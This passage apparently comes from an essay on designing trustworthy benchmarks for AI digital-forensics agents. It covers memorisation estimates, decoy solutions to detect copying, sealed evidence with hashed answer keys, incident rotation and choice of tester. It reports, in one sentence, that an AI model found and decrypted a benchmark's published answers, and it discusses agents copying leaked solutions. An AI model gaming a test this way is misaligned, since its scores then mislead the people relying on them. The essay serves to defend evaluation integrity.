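The tester should stage the new versions from scratch, because changing names inside a finished disk image would leave inconsistencies that a good investigator might report as tampering.

Results from the last test can give a rough estimate of how much memory contributed. Suppose the agent remembers a share m of the expected findings and would find a share R of the rest by investigating. Its score on the original case is then

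recall = m + (1 − m) × R

When m = 1, recall is 1.00 whatever the value of R, so an agent that cannot investigate at all could still get a recall of 1.00. If the agent scores 0.80 on the original and 0.60 on the version with a different solution, then R is about 0.60 and m = (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.50. This calculation assumes that the two versions are equally hard and that memories of the original don't mislead the agent in the new version. If they do, the score on the new version will be lower than R.

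*Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) applies a similar idea to information an agent receives during a test. It compares the results when the agent receives a correct value and when it receives a matching incorrect one. A tester could put a false M57 solution where the agent's web search would find it. If the false solution appears in the agent's report, the agent is copying. This method detects only what the agent picks up during the run, so it cannot replace the tests for memory.

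### A workable arrangement

A tester can keep much of CFTT's openness by delaying the publication of some material:

| Material | While the test is in use | After retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and scoring rules | Public | Public |
| Practice images and their keys | Public | Public |
| Test images | Sealed | Public |
| Keys to the test images | Sealed, but with a public hash | Public |
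| Transcripts and reports | Sealed | Public |

Developers use the practice images to find missing file readers and broken tools, and nobody treats scores on them as evidence of reliability. For the real test, developers give the agent to the tester, who runs it.

The public hash stops the tester from quietly changing the key after seeing the results. Before the first run, the tester adds a long random string to the key, calculates the hash of the whole file and publishes the hash with the date. When the test is retired, the tester releases the key and the random string, and anyone can repeat the calculation. If the tester had altered even one entry, the hash would not match. The random string is necessary because answers can be short, and without it a developer could hash likely answers until one matched.

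A matching hash proves that the answer key is the original, but the key may still be wrong. If adjudicators correct it, the tester should report the scores under both versions.

Hosted models are hard to test on sealed evidence because the harness sends pieces of the evidence to the company that runs the model. Unless that company agrees not to keep the data or train on it, the tester should assume that each image is exposed after its first use. A model with downloadable weights avoids the problem because the tester can run it on a computer with no outside connection.

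Whether to allow web access is harder to decide. Investigators routinely look up addresses and suspicious files, so a test without web access is less realistic. Searching does less harm with a sealed incident than with M57, because a sealed incident has no published solution, but an agent might upload part of the evidence to a public scanning service. A saved copy of the usual lookup services would let the agent search without revealing any evidence.

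Even sealed incidents become a less reliable test with repeated use. A developer who submits ten slightly different versions of an agent and keeps the best score is fitting the agent to the test without seeing it. The tester should therefore limit each developer to, say, one submission per quarter and replace some of the incidents each time. Software like LEGION's can easily generate new instances, but they share a plot, so the tester also needs new plots.

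Suppose a test has 24 incidents and the tester replaces six every quarter. Each incident then stays in use for a year, and consecutive tests share 18 incidents, which makes their scores comparable. The six new ones also provide a check for leaks, since an agent that had somehow learned the old incidents should do worse on the new ones. The check is weak, though. If recall varies by 20 points between incidents and by 10 between runs, as in the earlier example, and the tester runs each incident three times, the standard error of the difference is

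√(20²/6 + 10²/18 + 20²/18 + 10²/54) ≈ 9.8 points

A single agent would have to score about 19 points lower on the new incidents before the tester could rule out chance at the 95 per cent level. Comparing several agents helps, because all of them should score lower if the new incidents are simply harder.

### Secrecy, outside checking and cost

Sealing the evidence also hides the tester's mistakes, including giveaways like the one in DARPA's data. A developer whose agent scores poorly has good reason to ask whether the answer key was wrong.

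Digital Corpora has long made its images public while restricting the official answer keys. According to Digital Corpora's *Solutions*, the keys are encrypted files that all open with the same password, which the site gives only to teachers at accredited institutions and to some government trainers and researchers. This did not keep the answers to the Jean case secret, because people who had the images could solve the case and publish their own answers. The restriction also hindered legitimate checking. When a doctoral student asked for the Patents key to verify his research, the site told him to have his adviser ask. To keep answers secret, a tester has to keep the images private too, and must not post an encrypted key where the agent can reach it. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found and decrypted the published answers to BrowseComp.

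Retirement lets outsiders check the evidence, but only after a delay (a year in the example above). Until then, the tester can ask a human examiner from another organisation to work each case without the key, then compare the examiner's findings with it. This would catch many entries missing from the key and some giveaways. The tester can also let developers appeal a result to a reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement. A score from a sealed test should still count as provisional until other people have been able to examine the evidence.

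If an incident takes ten working days to design, stage and check, producing 24 new ones a year takes 240 days, roughly a full-time job. Halving the set to 12 would halve the work, but the standard error of an agent's average recall would rise from about 4.2 to 6.0 points. Coverage would suffer more, because even 24 incidents divided among Windows, Linux, cloud services and phones leave only six for each, too few to say much about any of them. A tester with a small budget should cover one environment properly and name it in the test's title.

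### Who should run the test

Four kinds of organisation could do this work, and their weaknesses differ:

| Tester | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Standards body | Has no product to sell and publishes its methods | Slow |
| Contest organiser | Tests many agents at once, with judges who try to break them | Chooses what to publish and may never repeat the test |
| Group of laboratories | Shares the cost and brings in different ideas about attacks | More people hold sealed evidence, and members may keep bad results private |
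| Customer | Tests on its own systems and its own false alarms | Sees few intrusions and rarely publishes |

A standards body such as NIST is the most credible choice to write the specification, particularly if a committee of users chooses what to test, as at CFTT. It is less suited to certifying particular agents because its reports can take a year, and the tested system might no longer exist by the time the report appears.

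A contest is much faster. Find Evil!, for example, went from launch to winners in under five months. A contest also attracts people who enjoy finding weaknesses. But entrants choose to take part, so the results don't cover commercial products whose makers didn't enter. The organiser could easily fix the main fault of Find Evil! by publishing hashes of the answer keys at the start and all the case scores at the end.

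A group of laboratories could supply most of the sealed incidents, as Federated Testing does with tests of conventional tools. Six laboratories could each build four incidents a year, which would take each one 40 working days under the assumption above. Each would hold only its own evidence and that of one partner whose work it checks, so a leak from one laboratory would expose at most eight of the 24 incidents. The incidents would also reflect six laboratories' assumptions about how intruders behave, rather than those of a single laboratory. The group should require members to register each test before running it, to prevent them from hiding unwelcome results.

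Customers can test how an agent handles their own ordinary activity, which no shared test can measure. A company could replay several hundred old alerts that its staff have already investigated, without telling the agent the outcomes, and count how often it reports malicious activity. The staff's verdicts may be wrong, so someone should recheck the cases where the agent disagrees with them. The company could also hire a security firm to stage an intrusion and keep the plan from the agent's developer. One staged intrusion gives only a very rough estimate of recall, but it can quickly reveal basic problems, such as the agent being unable to read the company's firewall logs.
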